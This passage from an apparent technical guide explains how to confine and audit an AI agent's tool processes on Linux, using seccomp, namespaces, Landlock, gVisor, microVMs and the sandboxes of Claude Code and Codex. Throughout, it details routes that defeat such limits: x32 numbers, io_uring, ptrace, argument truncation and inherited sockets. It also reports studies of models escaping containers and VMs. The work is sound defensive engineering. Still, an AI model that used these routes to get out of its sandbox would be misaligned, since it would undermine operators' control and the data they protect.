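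Next, the program tries to upload the contract and uses call 41 to create a socket, so the filter jumps from step 5 to step 8. The kernel returns the error without creating a socket, and Python reports that the operation is not permitted. The program never makes call 42 because it has no socket to connect. The filter also blocks call 42 in case the process inherited a socket that the harness had created but not yet connected.

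The operator could instead have the filter kill the process at step 8. That would end the program at its first attempt, but it would also end harmless programs that load a library which tries to use the network when it starts. If the filter returns an error, those programs can carry on, but the harness will probably pass the error message back to the model, which may then try another way to reach the network.

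A reviewer can check the whole filter on paper because it has only five paths: the wrong architecture, a system call number above the limit, call 41, call 42, and any other call. Tracing these paths shows how the filter handles every system call that any program could make. The filter itself meets Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse, though the kernel that runs it is enormous.

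A seccomp filter slows a program only slightly. Kerrisk repeatedly made one of the fastest system calls, which returns the ID of a process's parent, under a filter that ran six instructions for each permitted call. The calls took 25 per cent longer than without the filter. Calls that do more work, such as reading from a disk, slow down by a much smaller proportion.

### One call with several numbers

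Steps 2 and 4 are there because the same processor can accept system calls under more than one numbering. A 64-bit x86 processor can also run 32-bit programs, which use an older numbering, and even a 64-bit program can make calls in the 32-bit way. In the 32-bit numbering, 41 copies a file descriptor, 42 creates a pipe between processes, and 102 performs socket operations. In the 64-bit numbering, 102 returns the user's ID, so there is no reason to block it. A filter without step 2 would therefore block the two harmless 32-bit calls and let a program create a socket with call 102. The Linux kernel documentation describes failing to check the architecture as the biggest pitfall in using filters.

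Step 4 deals with x32, another set of system call numbers for 64-bit x86 processors. x32 calls have the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit calls, so step 2 does not catch them. x32 adds 1,073,741,824 to each ordinary number, so the call that creates a socket changes from 41 to 1,073,741,865. A filter that blocked only 41 would let the x32 call through.

The same check makes the filter fail safely on other hardware. On a 64-bit ARM server, the call that creates a socket is number 198, which the filter does not check for. But the architecture code would not match at step 2, so the kernel would kill every tool process at its first system call, and the operator would soon notice.

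### Forbidden lists and allowed lists

The filter above forbids two calls and allows the rest. A filter can instead allow only the calls that the tool process needs. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend this approach wherever possible, mainly because a list of forbidden calls needs an update whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call.

Suppose an operator had written the two-call filter in 2018 and never changed it. Linux gained io_uring in 2019, and later versions of io_uring can create and connect sockets, so a kernel update would have opened a new route to the network. If the filter had instead listed the allowed calls, the kernel would have refused the io_uring calls because they were not on the list.

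A forbidden list can also miss calls that already exist. Call 53, socketpair, creates two local sockets connected to each other. Linux lets some of these sockets send messages to the local sockets of other programs, including the system's logging service. If that service copies its logs to another machine, a tool process could send a contract out through it. The operator should add call 53 to the forbidden list, even though some Python libraries use it for legitimate purposes.

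Lists of allowed calls go out of date too, because the libraries that make system calls for programs can change which calls they use. In version 2.26 of the standard C library, for instance, the function for opening files switched from the call named open to a newer one named openat. After that update, a filter that allowed open but not openat would have prevented programs from opening files, and somebody would investigate because the programs broke. If a filter forbade only open, programs could open files despite it, and people might not notice.

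For the contracts agent, it is also hard to know which system calls to allow, because the model writes a different program for each awkward file. The operator can first set the filter to log calls without blocking them, run the agent on a sample of contracts, and build the list from the log. But an unusual contract may later need a call that was not in the sample. Returning "function not implemented" instead of "operation not permitted" can reduce the resulting failures, because many libraries respond to that error by trying an older call.

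A new kernel version can weaken a filter that permits only a list of allowed calls. The filter still blocks calls that the new version adds, but an allowed call can gain new options and functions. An auditor should therefore know which kernel version was running throughout the period of the claim, and ask for a fresh review of the filter if the version changed.

Some agent sandboxes use forbidden lists anyway. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that uses one because other kernel rules already restrict its file and network access, so the list only has to cover what those rules leave out. That is reasonable when a second mechanism blocks the network. If only the filter keeps the tool process off the network, the operator should use an allowed list.

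### The gap between check and use

A filter can test system call arguments that are plain numbers. For example, the call that opens a file takes a number that specifies whether to read, write or create the file. Kerrisk shows a filter that lets a program open files for reading, returns an error if the program tries to open one for writing, and kills the program if it tries to create one.

Other arguments, such as file paths, are pointers, which are the addresses in the process's memory where the data starts. A filter can read the pointer but not the path stored there, so it cannot distinguish the contracts folder from the summaries folder. The operator has to separate the two with another mechanism, such as Landlock, which restricts access to parts of the file system. The destination of a connection is also behind a pointer, so a filter could not limit the harness's connections to the model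 provider's address. The firm relies on a firewall for that.

Seccomp filters are deliberately prevented from reading file paths in memory. Suppose that they could, and that a tool process has two threads. The first thread asks to open a file in the summaries folder for writing. The filter reads the path from memory and approves it. Before the kernel reads the path, the second thread overwrites it with the path of a file that the harness will later run. The kernel then opens that file, which the filter never approved. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A seccomp filter avoids it by testing only the values in the registers, which another thread cannot change after the check.

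A filter can fail even when the argument it checks is a plain number. When a program creates a socket, the first argument gives the kind of network, with 1 for local sockets and 2 for the most common kind of internet socket. The register holds 64 bits, but the kernel uses only the lower 32 bits of this argument. A program can therefore put 4,294,967,298 in the register, which is 2 plus 2^32. If a filter forbids 2 but compares the whole register, it finds no match and lets the call through, and the kernel discards the upper half and creates an internet socket. A filter that allows only 1 would refuse the call. For the contracts agent, refusing every kind of socket is simpler.

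Filters can also refer calls to a supervisor, an ordinary process that can follow pointers into the tool process's memory if it has permission. The kernel suspends the call while the supervisor reads the path and decides whether to let the call continue. If the supervisor allows it, the kernel reads the path from memory again, and another thread may have changed it in the meantime. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* page therefore warns that this mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". Its purpose is to let a supervisor do things on behalf of a process that lacks the privileges to do them itself. For instance, a container manager might attach a disk for a program inside the container.

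A signal can interrupt the suspended call while the supervisor is still working on it, and the process may then reuse the memory that held the path. The supervisor would read the new contents and act on them. To prevent this, it has to check with the kernel, after every read and before using the result, that the original call is still waiting.

A supervisor can close the gap by never telling the kernel to continue. When a program in Wang and Zheng's sandbox asks for a connection to a particular host, the supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so later changes to the original have no effect. Starting a new program is harder, because the call has to run in the process that made it. The supervisor first freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding the call's arguments, and refuses the call if it cannot freeze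 them all.

This works, but the supervisor then becomes part of the trusted base. It can place open files and sockets into the process it supervises, so a faulty supervisor could give a tool process the connection that the filter is meant to prevent. The contracts agent needs no such decisions, so its operator can leave them out.

### Connections that are already open

The filter does not stop the tool process from sending data over connections it inherited from the harness. It has to allow call 1, which writes data, because the process needs that call to write summaries and return output to the harness. The filter cannot distinguish these uses from sending a contract, because the descriptor argument is only a number and does not show whether it refers to a file or a socket.

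Even seccomp's strict mode permits reading and writing through any open file descriptor, so the worksheet has the harness close its other descriptors before it starts a tool process.

### io_uring

With io_uring, a process writes its requests to memory it shares with the kernel, then makes a single system call to notify the kernel that they are waiting. A seccomp filter can inspect that call but not the requests, so it cannot distinguish a request to read a file from a request to connect to a remote machine.

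For years this left people who wrote filters with only one safe option. As Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* explained, they could forbid the call that sets up io_uring, which stopped the process from using it at all. Axboe, who maintains io_uring, described this as unfortunate because it kept the faster interface out of containers. Lix, a tool for building software packages, takes this option, according to its release note *Block io_uring in the Linux sandbox*. It refuses all io_uring calls with the error that a kernel without io_uring would give.

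Axboe's change added filters for individual io_uring requests. It went into Linux 7.0, according to the kernel developer Thorsten Leemhuis. These filters can, for example, allow reading files but refuse to create sockets. Like seccomp filters, they pass from a process to its children, cannot be removed, and require the process to set no_new_privs first, according to liburing's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* page. An option can also refuse every kind of request that has no filter of its own, which turns the filters into an allowlist.

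The new filters can examine some data that seccomp filters cannot. The kernel copies a request's data into its own memory before it runs the filter, so the process cannot change the data after the check. An addition for Linux 7.2 (Linux kernel stable tree, *kernel/linux.git/io_uring/net.c, branch v7.2-rc7*, 2026) uses this to let a filter test the internet address and port of a connection, which a seccomp filter still cannot do for the ordinary connect call.

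However, a seccomp filter does not apply to io_uring queues that existed before the process installed the filter. A tool process that inherits such a queue from the harness could use it without restriction. A program that extracts text from contracts does not need io_uring, so the operator should refuse all three io_uring calls (numbers 425 to 427), which blocks the use of inherited queues as well as new ones.

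### Tracing other processes

A debugger controls another program through ptrace (call 101), which can read and change that program's memory and alter its system calls. For several years, a program could use this to get around seccomp by making a harmless call and having a cooperating debugger change it into a forbidden one after the filter had approved it. Cook (2016), in *[PATCH] seccomp*, described this as a well-known limitation that had forced people to forbid ptrace in their filters. Cook proposed running the filter again after the debugger's changes, and Linux has done this since version 4.8.

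The filter should also stop the tool process from tracing other processes, because it doesn't restrict what those processes do. If the harness runs under the same user account and the server's settings allow it, a tool process could attach to the harness and make it open a connection, which the kernel would allow because the harness has no such filter. Two other calls are dangerous for the same reason: call 311 writes into another process's memory, and call 438 copies a descriptor from another process, possibly the one for the harness's connection to the model provider.

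Refusing these three calls by number still leaves the harness's memory exposed, because Linux also presents each process's memory as a file. A program with permission to trace the harness can open that file and write to it, and the filter cannot distinguish this from any other use of a file. The operator should therefore run the harness under a separate user account or hide it from the tool process.

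### What a correct filter establishes

Suppose the operator extends the contracts filter to refuse nine calls: the three that create or connect sockets, the three for io_uring and the three that interfere with other processes. This adds only seven comparisons, bringing the filter to 16 instructions, so a person can still check every path. Once the child process installs the filter, the kernel will not carry out any of those nine calls for that process or its descendants, no matter what code the model writes or which set of call numbers it uses.

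That statement depends on four assumptions:

- The kernel runs the filter correctly, and no flaw in the rest of the kernel lets a process escape it.
- The filter in force is the one that the operator reviewed, which an auditor can check by reading it back from the kernel.
- The child process installed the filter before it ran any code that the model chose.
- Nobody with root powers suspended it.

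Even if all four hold, the statement shows only that a tool process cannot create a socket or connect one. To conclude that the process cannot send a contract out, the operator must also show that the process inherited no connections and cannot get another program to send the contract for it. The filter also does not prevent covert channels. It cannot even stop a process from reading the clock, because on most systems this does not require a system call.

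The Linux kernel documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes, and recommends other mechanisms for controlling what a program does and where information goes. This is clearly right about files, since a filter cannot tell one path from another. It also applies to the claim that the agent cannot send the contracts anywhere, because that claim is about where information goes. Strict mode comes closest to an exception. A process that can only calculate and use the descriptors it was given is well confined if somebody chose those descriptors carefully, but very few useful programs can run that way.

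An auditor should still count the filter as evidence. Creating a socket takes a single system call with a known number, so a filter can refuse it reliably without help from any other mechanism. An operator who claims only that tool processes cannot create sockets can rely mainly on the filter to support that claim.

According to the documentation, though, filters are mainly meant to reduce the kernel code that a program can reach. Linux has several hundred system calls, and most programs use only some of them. A flaw in any of the unused calls could still let a hostile program take control of the kernel and switch off all the restrictions on itself. The nine-call filter barely reduces this risk because it leaves hundreds of calls available. An allowed list blocks most of them, which makes it more reasonable to assume that the program cannot take control of the kernel.

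## Limiting files, network and hardware with sandboxes

A sandbox adds mechanisms that limit which files, networks, devices and other processes a program can reach. A seccomp filter alone cannot block the contracts folder while allowing the summaries folder, and it does not stop another program from sending a contract on the tool process's behalf. The sandbox mechanisms support different claims about what an agent cannot do, and several would leave the contracts exposed if used alone.

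### Namespaces and dropped privileges

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that all processes on the machine normally share. Containers consist largely of namespaces.

A new network namespace has a single interface, which lets the programs inside it reach only each other. If the tool process runs in one and tries to connect to a remote machine, the kernel finds no route and returns an error. The process may still be able to create a socket, so the namespace supports the claim "cannot connect to another machine" but not "cannot create a socket", which needs the filter. The namespace also cuts off services that listen on the server's internal network address, such as a local name server.

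A tool process in a separate network namespace could still use a socket that it inherited from the harness, because a socket belongs to the namespace where a program created it. The process can also reach local sockets, known as Unix sockets, many of which appear as files.

A mount namespace can hide files from an agent's tool process by giving the process its own arrangement of folders. The sandbox starts with an empty root folder and attaches only what the tool needs, read-only where possible. The tool process cannot open a file elsewhere on the server because no path leads to it. Linux presents most hardware as files too, so the sandbox can leave out disks, cameras and graphics cards in the same way. A process namespace hides other programs, so the tool process cannot trace them or send them signals.

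A process with full root powers could undo many of the sandbox's limits by joining the server's main network namespace, mounting the missing folders or creating a device file for a missing disk. The sandbox therefore drops all of root's capabilities, sets no_new_privs and runs the program under an account that owns nothing else on the server. These steps are evidence that the process cannot use root's powers to loosen the other limits.

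### Landlock

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a process without root privileges restrict its own access to files and network ports. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a program first lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading files, writing files and connecting over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. The kernel then denies these actions except where a rule allows them. For the contracts agent, one rule would allow reading in the contracts folder and another would allow reading and writing in the summaries folder. With no rule for any network port, the kernel would refuse every new TCP connection.

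Unlike the seccomp filter, Landlock can apply different rules to different folders, and a second thread cannot defeat its check by changing a path in memory. Landlock also stops the tool process from tracing the harness or opening the file that represents the harness's memory, because a process under Landlock can trace only processes with the same or tighter restrictions. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and no process can remove them.

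The limits of Landlock matter for what an operator can claim:

- Any kind of action that the program leaves off its list stays allowed.
- Files that the process opened before it restricted itself stay open.
- Network rules specify ports and not addresses, so Landlock could not restrict the harness to the model provider.
- The TCP rules cover only TCP. Related protocols such as SCTP and Multipath TCP stay open, and UDP, which carries most name lookups, needs separate rules that Landlock gained in its tenth version.
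- Landlock cannot yet restrict changes to a file's permissions, timestamps or extended attributes, which are labels that programs can attach to a file. If the ordinary file permissions allow it, a tool process could put contract text in a label on a file outside the summaries folder. Attaching that folder read-only prevents this.

What a ruleset enforces also depends on the kernel version. Salaün's documentation for Linux 7.2 includes the UDP rules, and the October 2026 edition adds rules that stop a process from using capabilities or creating namespaces. The new rules are useful for a tool process because any process can normally create a user namespace, in which it holds all of root's capabilities over that namespace's resources. This exposes kernel code that ordinary programs cannot otherwise reach.

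The sample code in the Landlock documentation checks the kernel's Landlock version and drops any restriction the kernel does not support. If the kernel has no Landlock, the code prints a message and continues. This is sensible for a desktop program that has to run on many machines, but an operator who claims that an agent cannot perform an action should configure the launcher not to start the tool process if the kernel lacks a restriction the claim depends on.

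### Resource limits

Linux can cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs uses. These caps support claims such as "cannot use more than 2 GB of memory". They add little support to the contracts claim, because an upload needs hardly any resources. They also prevent a runaway program from using up the resources that the harness or the event-recording software needs. A time limit gives a program attacking the kernel fewer chances per run.

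### Adding a second kernel

With all the mechanisms above, the tool process still makes its system calls to the server's own kernel. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles those calls instead. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, which intercepts the tool process's system calls and handles them in its own code, making a much smaller set of calls to the real kernel. The tool process would normally have to take over gVisor before it could attack the real kernel.

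Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, five of them with a severity above 9 out of 10, but only one in user-space kernels such as gVisor. The comparison probably overstates gVisor's advantage, since far more people use Docker and look for flaws in it. Lu and colleagues also rate gVisor's compatibility with existing programs as high, but Wang and Zheng write that it causes compatibility and speed problems for build tools. The firm would have to test gVisor with the libraries its agent uses.

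A virtual machine gives programs their own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, and uses processor features to keep it separate from the host, the real machine. A program called a virtual machine monitor supplies the guest's disk, network card and other devices in software. Amazon's Firecracker is a monitor for small virtual machines, or microVMs, and supplies very few devices. Amazon uses it for Lambda and Fargate, cloud services that run customers' code (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*).

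If the virtual machine monitor supplies no network card, the guest has nothing to send data through, and even a program that gains root access inside the guest cannot add one. A virtual machine therefore supports claims about hardware well. But the harness still has to pass contracts in and get summaries out, and the operator has to examine whatever route carries them.

### Starting with no access

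The mechanisms described so far remove access that a program would otherwise have. With WebAssembly and Capsicum, a program has only the access it is given.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, originally for web browsers, that has no instruction for making a system call. A WebAssembly program can only calculate within its own block of memory and call functions supplied by the software that runs it, called the runtime. If the runtime supplies a function for reading contracts and none for using the network, the program cannot connect to anything. A reviewer can check the list of supplied functions in much the same way as a short seccomp filter. The claim that the program cannot connect still depends on the runtime, because a flaw in it would give the program all the access that the runtime's own process has. If the runtime is part of the harness, that includes the connection to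 the model provider. The program also needs versions of Python and its libraries compiled for WebAssembly, which is awkward for an agent that writes a different program for each file.

Capsicum is part of the FreeBSD operating system. Once a process enters Capsicum's capability mode, the kernel refuses requests that refer to things by a global name, such as a file path from the root folder or a network address. The process can use only the file descriptors it already holds and those that other processes pass to it. Each descriptor can carry its own limits, such as permission to read but not write. (Capsicum calls these restricted descriptors "capabilities", but they are unrelated to Linux capabilities, which are units of root power.) An auditor can therefore find everything the process can reach directly by listing its descriptors. Ordinary programs open files by path, so developers have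 to adapt them to run in capability mode. Seccomp's strict mode has the same problem in a more severe form.

The table compares all eight mechanisms. The startup times are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng.

| Mechanism | Claim it supports | Trusted base | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Cannot connect to another machine, or open files and devices that the sandbox leaves out | The host kernel and the program that sets up the sandbox | About 30 ms to start |
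| Dropped privileges | Cannot use an administrator's operations to loosen other limits | The host kernel | Almost none |
| Landlock | Cannot open files outside given folders, or use TCP and UDP ports without permission | The host kernel, in a recent enough version | A few milliseconds to start |
| Resource limits | Cannot use more than a set amount of memory, processor time or processes | The host kernel | Large jobs may fail |
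| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Cannot make system calls directly to the host kernel | gVisor, and the part of the host kernel that it uses | About 200 ms to start; slower system calls |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Cannot use any device that the monitor does not supply | The monitor, the processor and the host kernel's virtualisation code | About 100 ms to start; memory for a second kernel |
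| WebAssembly | Cannot do anything except calculate and call the supplied functions | The runtime and the functions it supplies | Needs specially compiled programs |
| Capsicum | Cannot reach anything for which it holds no descriptor | The FreeBSD kernel and whoever chose the descriptors | Needs FreeBSD and adapted programs |

### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for developers' own machines, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. It needs no root privileges, container images or namespaces. Its main idea is to divide the rules between the kernel and a supervisor, depending on when each rule can be decided.

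Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp for rules that can be set before the program starts, such as which folders it may read, which TCP ports it may use and which system calls it may never make. The kernel enforces these rules on its own. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the program does while it runs, such as the host it tries to contact, the arguments it passes to another program or the web page it requests. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can make a decision safely, Sandlock refuses the operation. It also refuses to start on Linux kernels older than 6.12, where Landlock lacks some restrictions that Sandlock needs.

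Sandlock creates a child process, which applies the restrictions to itself and waits for the supervisor to connect before running the agent's command. This order prevents the command from starting unprotected.

The contracts agent needs only fixed rules, but a firm whose agent had to download software from one named site would depend on the supervisor. The kernel version also affects which rules need the supervisor. Sandlock handles permitted UDP traffic through the supervisor because Landlock could not restrict UDP when Wang and Zheng wrote the paper, but a newer kernel could itself enforce simple UDP port rules.

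Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different limits. One stage might read the contracts without network access, while a second has network access but can read only what the first passes to it. Sandlock does not check what passes between stages, so the separation depends on how the developer defines them. If the first stage passes on a whole contract, the second can send it out.

On a six-core AMD machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start-up time of a simple command, while Docker's total time was about 44 times Sandlock's. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76 per cent of the unrestricted speed. This test was favourable to Sandlock because its supervisor had little to do after Redis had set up its listening socket. When Wang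 and Zheng sent short messages through the supervisor, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added delay would be noticeable in a program that exchanges many small messages, but it is negligible compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

There is less evidence that Sandlock is secure. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including trying to read a file outside the permitted folders and connect to a forbidden host, and all gave the right result. These checks confirm that the rules work for ordinary requests, but none involved an attacker trying to break the supervisor or the kernel. Sandlock's security model assumes that both are sound. Its memory limit is also weaker than the kernel's, because the supervisor counts memory that programs request through certain system calls but misses some other growth. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM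 when mutually hostile users share a machine.

### How Claude Code and Codex confine commands

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used agents that write software and run commands on the user's own machine. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a tool that builds sandboxes from namespaces without root privileges.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before each write, command or network request. Users approved about 93 per cent of these permission requests, and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands can read files, write only inside the working folder and use no network by default. This reduced permission requests by 84 per cent. Commands reach the internet through a Unix socket to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks which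 sites they may contact.

The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in tools, nor the hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) and separate tool servers that a user may add, so an inability claim that relies on the sandbox has the same limits. To cover everything with one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Anthropic provides a setting that turns this into a failure, which an operator needs to enable before claiming that the sandbox makes an action impossible.

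Codex also turns the network off and limits writing to the current workspace by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex adds a seccomp filter to bubblewrap. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including the one that holds Codex's settings. Codex can ask the user to approve an action outside the sandbox, and a single option turns off both the sandbox and the approvals. Internally, OpenAI uses administrator settings that allow only the sandboxed modes.

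Sandbox designs change quickly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access, but Codex now uses bubblewrap for this. A claim that relies on a product's sandbox should therefore specify the product's version. It also needs evidence that the sandbox was on. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 per cent of coding agent users ran their agents in a sandbox.

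### A full set of limits for the contracts agent

The operator of the contracts agent can put each tool process under all the kernel's limits in this order:

1. The harness starts a small launcher program and passes it no open descriptors except those for the program's input and output.
2. The launcher creates new namespaces. The system's libraries and the contracts folder appear read-only, the summaries folder is writable, and there is an empty temporary folder. The only devices are a few harmless ones, such as the source of random numbers.
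3. It limits the process to 2 GB of memory, 64 child processes and five minutes.
4. It drops all capabilities and sets no_new_privs.
5. It applies Landlock, which repeats the limits on files, allows no TCP or UDP port, and blocks Unix sockets that belong to programs outside the sandbox.
6. It installs the seccomp filter. This comes last because a filter that allows only listed calls would otherwise have to permit the calls that the earlier steps need.
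7. It starts Python with the model's program.

If any step fails, the launcher stops. The next table shows which limits close each route on the worksheet.

| Route | What closes it |
|---|---|
| New sockets and name lookups | Seccomp filter; network namespace; Landlock for TCP and UDP |
| Inherited connections | The harness, by closing its descriptors |
| Other system calls, including io_uring | Seccomp filter; network namespace, for new connections |
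| Helper programs | All of the limits, because child processes inherit them |
| Scheduled jobs | Mount namespace, which hides the scheduler; an account that may not schedule jobs |
| Local services | Network namespace; mount namespace; Landlock |
| Devices | Mount namespace; no capability to create device files |
| Shared folders, and files that trusted programs later run | Mount namespace and Landlock, which allow writing only to the summaries and temporary folders; the policy that no program runs summaries or copies them elsewhere automatically |

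Most routes have at least two safeguards. On 12 January, for example, the network namespace would still have blocked new connections to other machines while the seccomp filter was missing. Inherited connections have only one safeguard, the few lines of harness code that close descriptors. Neither a network namespace nor Landlock cuts off a connection that is already open, and the firewall would allow the harness's connection because it leads to the model provider. A mistake in those lines of code could therefore make the whole claim false, so the auditor should check them first.

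OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agent-written code on isolated machines, such as virtual machines. The firm could do this by putting the launcher and the tool processes in a microVM without a network card. The harness would stay outside, and its file descriptors would not exist in the microVM unless somebody passed them in. This would add a second safeguard against inherited connections.

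### When the boundary fails

Namespaces, Landlock, resource limits and seccomp filters are all parts of the same Linux kernel, so one reachable flaw in it could disable every limit at once. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and although much of that is for hardware that a given server lacks, millions of lines remain in the trusted base.

Agents can exploit weaknesses in sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading models could break out of containers with known weaknesses. A newer model soon reached the ceiling of the public benchmark. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, reported that an agent also escaped from a virtual machine, both before and after software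 updates.

An operator can no longer take for granted that the kernel has no flaw the agent could find. That assumption is more plausible for a tool process that runs for five minutes, has no network and can make only a few dozen kinds of system call than for an agent with free use of a whole virtual machine. But the harness starts a new tool process for each awkward file, so a model hijacked by a hostile document may get many attempts to find a flaw.

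A sandbox's weak point is often a component that is newer and smaller than the kernel. Anthropic found that the virtual machine software, seccomp and gVisor in its products had been dependable, but a proxy it wrote itself let files leave through an approved site. The operator of the contracts agent should therefore examine the launcher and the harness at least as closely as the kernel.

### Why layers do not multiply

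It is tempting to multiply the reliability of several layers. If each of two limits fails in 1 per cent of months, and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01 per cent of months, or one in 10,000. But limits in the same kernel do not fail independently. Let *c* be the chance of a failure that disables both, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that each limit fails for a reason of its own. The chance that both fail is then

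*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*.

If half of each limit's failures come from flaws in the shared kernel, *c* is 0.5 per cent and *a* and *b* are about the same. Both limits then fail together in about 0.5 per cent of months, which is 50 times the rate that simple multiplication gives. Adding a third limit in the same kernel would not bring the figure below 0.5 per cent.

A shared administrator has the same effect. One person with root access, or one faulty update to the launcher, can remove the namespaces, Landlock and the filter together. Failures are also less independent in an attack than in an accident, because an attacker who gets past one limit will immediately try to get past the next.

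Counting a sandbox's isolation mechanisms can overstate its protection, because one attack may defeat several of them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. The guest kernel enforces four of them, and a program that gained root privileges in the guest could defeat all four. The other two are outside the guest and would survive, so Cowork has two layers of protection against that kind of attack.

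Extra limits in one kernel are still useful. Each protects against mistakes in the others' configuration, as on 12 January, and a strict seccomp filter makes a kernel flaw harder to reach, which lowers *c*. To protect against a flaw in the kernel itself, the operator needs a limit that runs outside it. The firm's firewall qualifies because it is a separate device run by a separate team, although it cannot stop traffic to the model provider.

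### Why a claim needs an expiry date

The worksheet for the contracts agent excludes unknown flaws in the trusted base. Once somebody publishes a flaw, the exclusion no longer covers it, so the claim can become unsupported even though nobody has changed the server.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes* reports that every successful breakout in its first tests used a publicly known vulnerability. An unpatched server is therefore an easy target, and the operator controls patching. The tests included only known kinds of weakness, so the result is not evidence that unknown flaws are rare.

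A claim that a sandbox prevents an action should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the operator does not install a relevant security fix within a stated time. That time should start when the software's developers publish the fix, even if the server's Linux distribution takes another week to package it, because attackers can study the fix once it is public. If a flaw becomes public before a fix exists, the claim should lapse at once unless another limit blocks the same route. A change of kernel, launcher or model should also trigger a review, because a new kernel or launcher can alter the limits and a new model may be better at finding flaws in them.

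Suppose the firm allows itself two days to install security fixes. On 14 January, the Linux developers disclose a flaw that would let a tool process take control of the kernel, and publish a fix the same day. If the firm installs the fix by 16 January, the claim can continue, provided it states that the firm tolerates known flaws for up to two days. If the firm waits until 20 January, the claim lapses on the 16th, and the firm can make a new one only from the 20th.

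## Checking that the restrictions are in force

The launcher's seven steps describe the restrictions the firm intends, but a running process may have fewer. For 40 minutes on 12 January, no tool process had a seccomp filter, but the settings file could have listed one the whole time. An auditor should therefore check the running processes first.

### Reading the state of running processes

Linux shows the state of each process in text files under /proc. Cook added a line for seccomp so that people could check from outside the process whether, for example, their build of Chrome was using it.

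The inspection has to cover every process that the tool process started. Following the links from parent to child is unreliable, because Linux assigns a new parent to any process whose own parent exits. Linux's list of the processes in the control group that enforces the sandbox's resource limits is better, because child processes join the group automatically. An inspection program that runs as root outside the sandbox can freeze the group, read each member's files and let the group continue.

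It should find the following values for the contracts agent. The Linux man page *proc_pid_status(5)* defines all but the last three, which come from other files in /proc.

| Item | Expected value | Meaning of other values |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | 2 | 0 means no seccomp, 1 means strict mode |
| Seccomp_filters | 1 | The number of filters attached |
| NoNewPrivs | 1 | 0 means that programs such as sudo still work |
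| The five capability masks | All zeros | Each 1 bit is a unit of root's power |
| TracerPid | 0 | The ID of a process that is tracing this one |
| Open descriptors | Input, output and errors, all leading to the harness | A socket or an io_uring queue is a possible way out |
| Namespace numbers | Different from the harness's | The same number means a shared namespace |
| Network interfaces | Only the internal one | Any other may lead to the network |

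The last row is necessary because a separate network namespace can still have a connection to the outside, and container software often sets up that connection by default.

TracerPid matters because a root process has to trace a process to suspend its filter, and the Seccomp line still reads 2 during the suspension. A process's main status file describes only its first thread, but filters belong to individual threads, so the inspection program has to read each thread's status file. The Threads line gives the number it should find.

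Some lines of the status file are missing on older kernels. NoNewPrivs appeared in Linux 4.10 and Seccomp_filters in 5.9, and a kernel built without seccomp has no Seccomp line at all. A script that raises an alarm only when it finds "Seccomp: 0" would therefore miss a server that cannot filter system calls. The script should raise an alarm unless it finds the expected value. The status file has no line for Landlock, so the operator has to test Landlock's rules by attempting actions they forbid.

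The launcher can pause each tool process after installing the seccomp filter and wait for the inspection program to release it. A daily inspection would miss most of these processes, which run for five minutes at most. One check during the pause is enough for the filter and no_new_privs, because a process cannot remove either. Descriptors can change later, so they need further checks while the program runs.

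### Reading back the filter

A Seccomp value of 2 means only that the process has a filter. A one-instruction filter that allows every call would produce the same value, so the auditor needs the filter's contents.

Linux can return an installed filter's instructions through its debugging interface. *seccomp/dump_seccomp_filter.c*, a short program by Kerrisk, does this. It attaches to the process, waits for it to stop, gets the number of instructions from the kernel, allocates memory for them and fetches them. Filter 0 is the newest and higher numbers are older, so the auditor counts up from 0 until the kernel reports that no such filter exists. A separate tool turns the bytes into a readable listing. Each instruction takes 8 bytes, so the 16-instruction contracts filter should come back as 128 bytes.

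The Linux man-pages list several conditions. The requesting program must hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a powerful administrator's capability, and must not be under seccomp itself. The kernel must be built with two options, one of which exists mainly for saving and restoring running programs. That option is worth checking for before the period of the claim begins, because an operator cannot easily add it later. According to *ptrace(2)* in the man-pages, attaching works on one thread at a time, so the auditor has to repeat the procedure for every thread.

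The auditor compares each filter's bytes with an approved copy. If the firm runs its harness in a container, the container software may have installed its own filter, in which case the tool process will have two. The kernel doesn't report which filters a process inherited. According to Andersen's *seccomp, ptrace*, the only way to find out is to compare their bytes with those of the parent's filters, and two identical filters can confuse the comparison. The operator should keep an approved copy of each filter and state how many the process should have.

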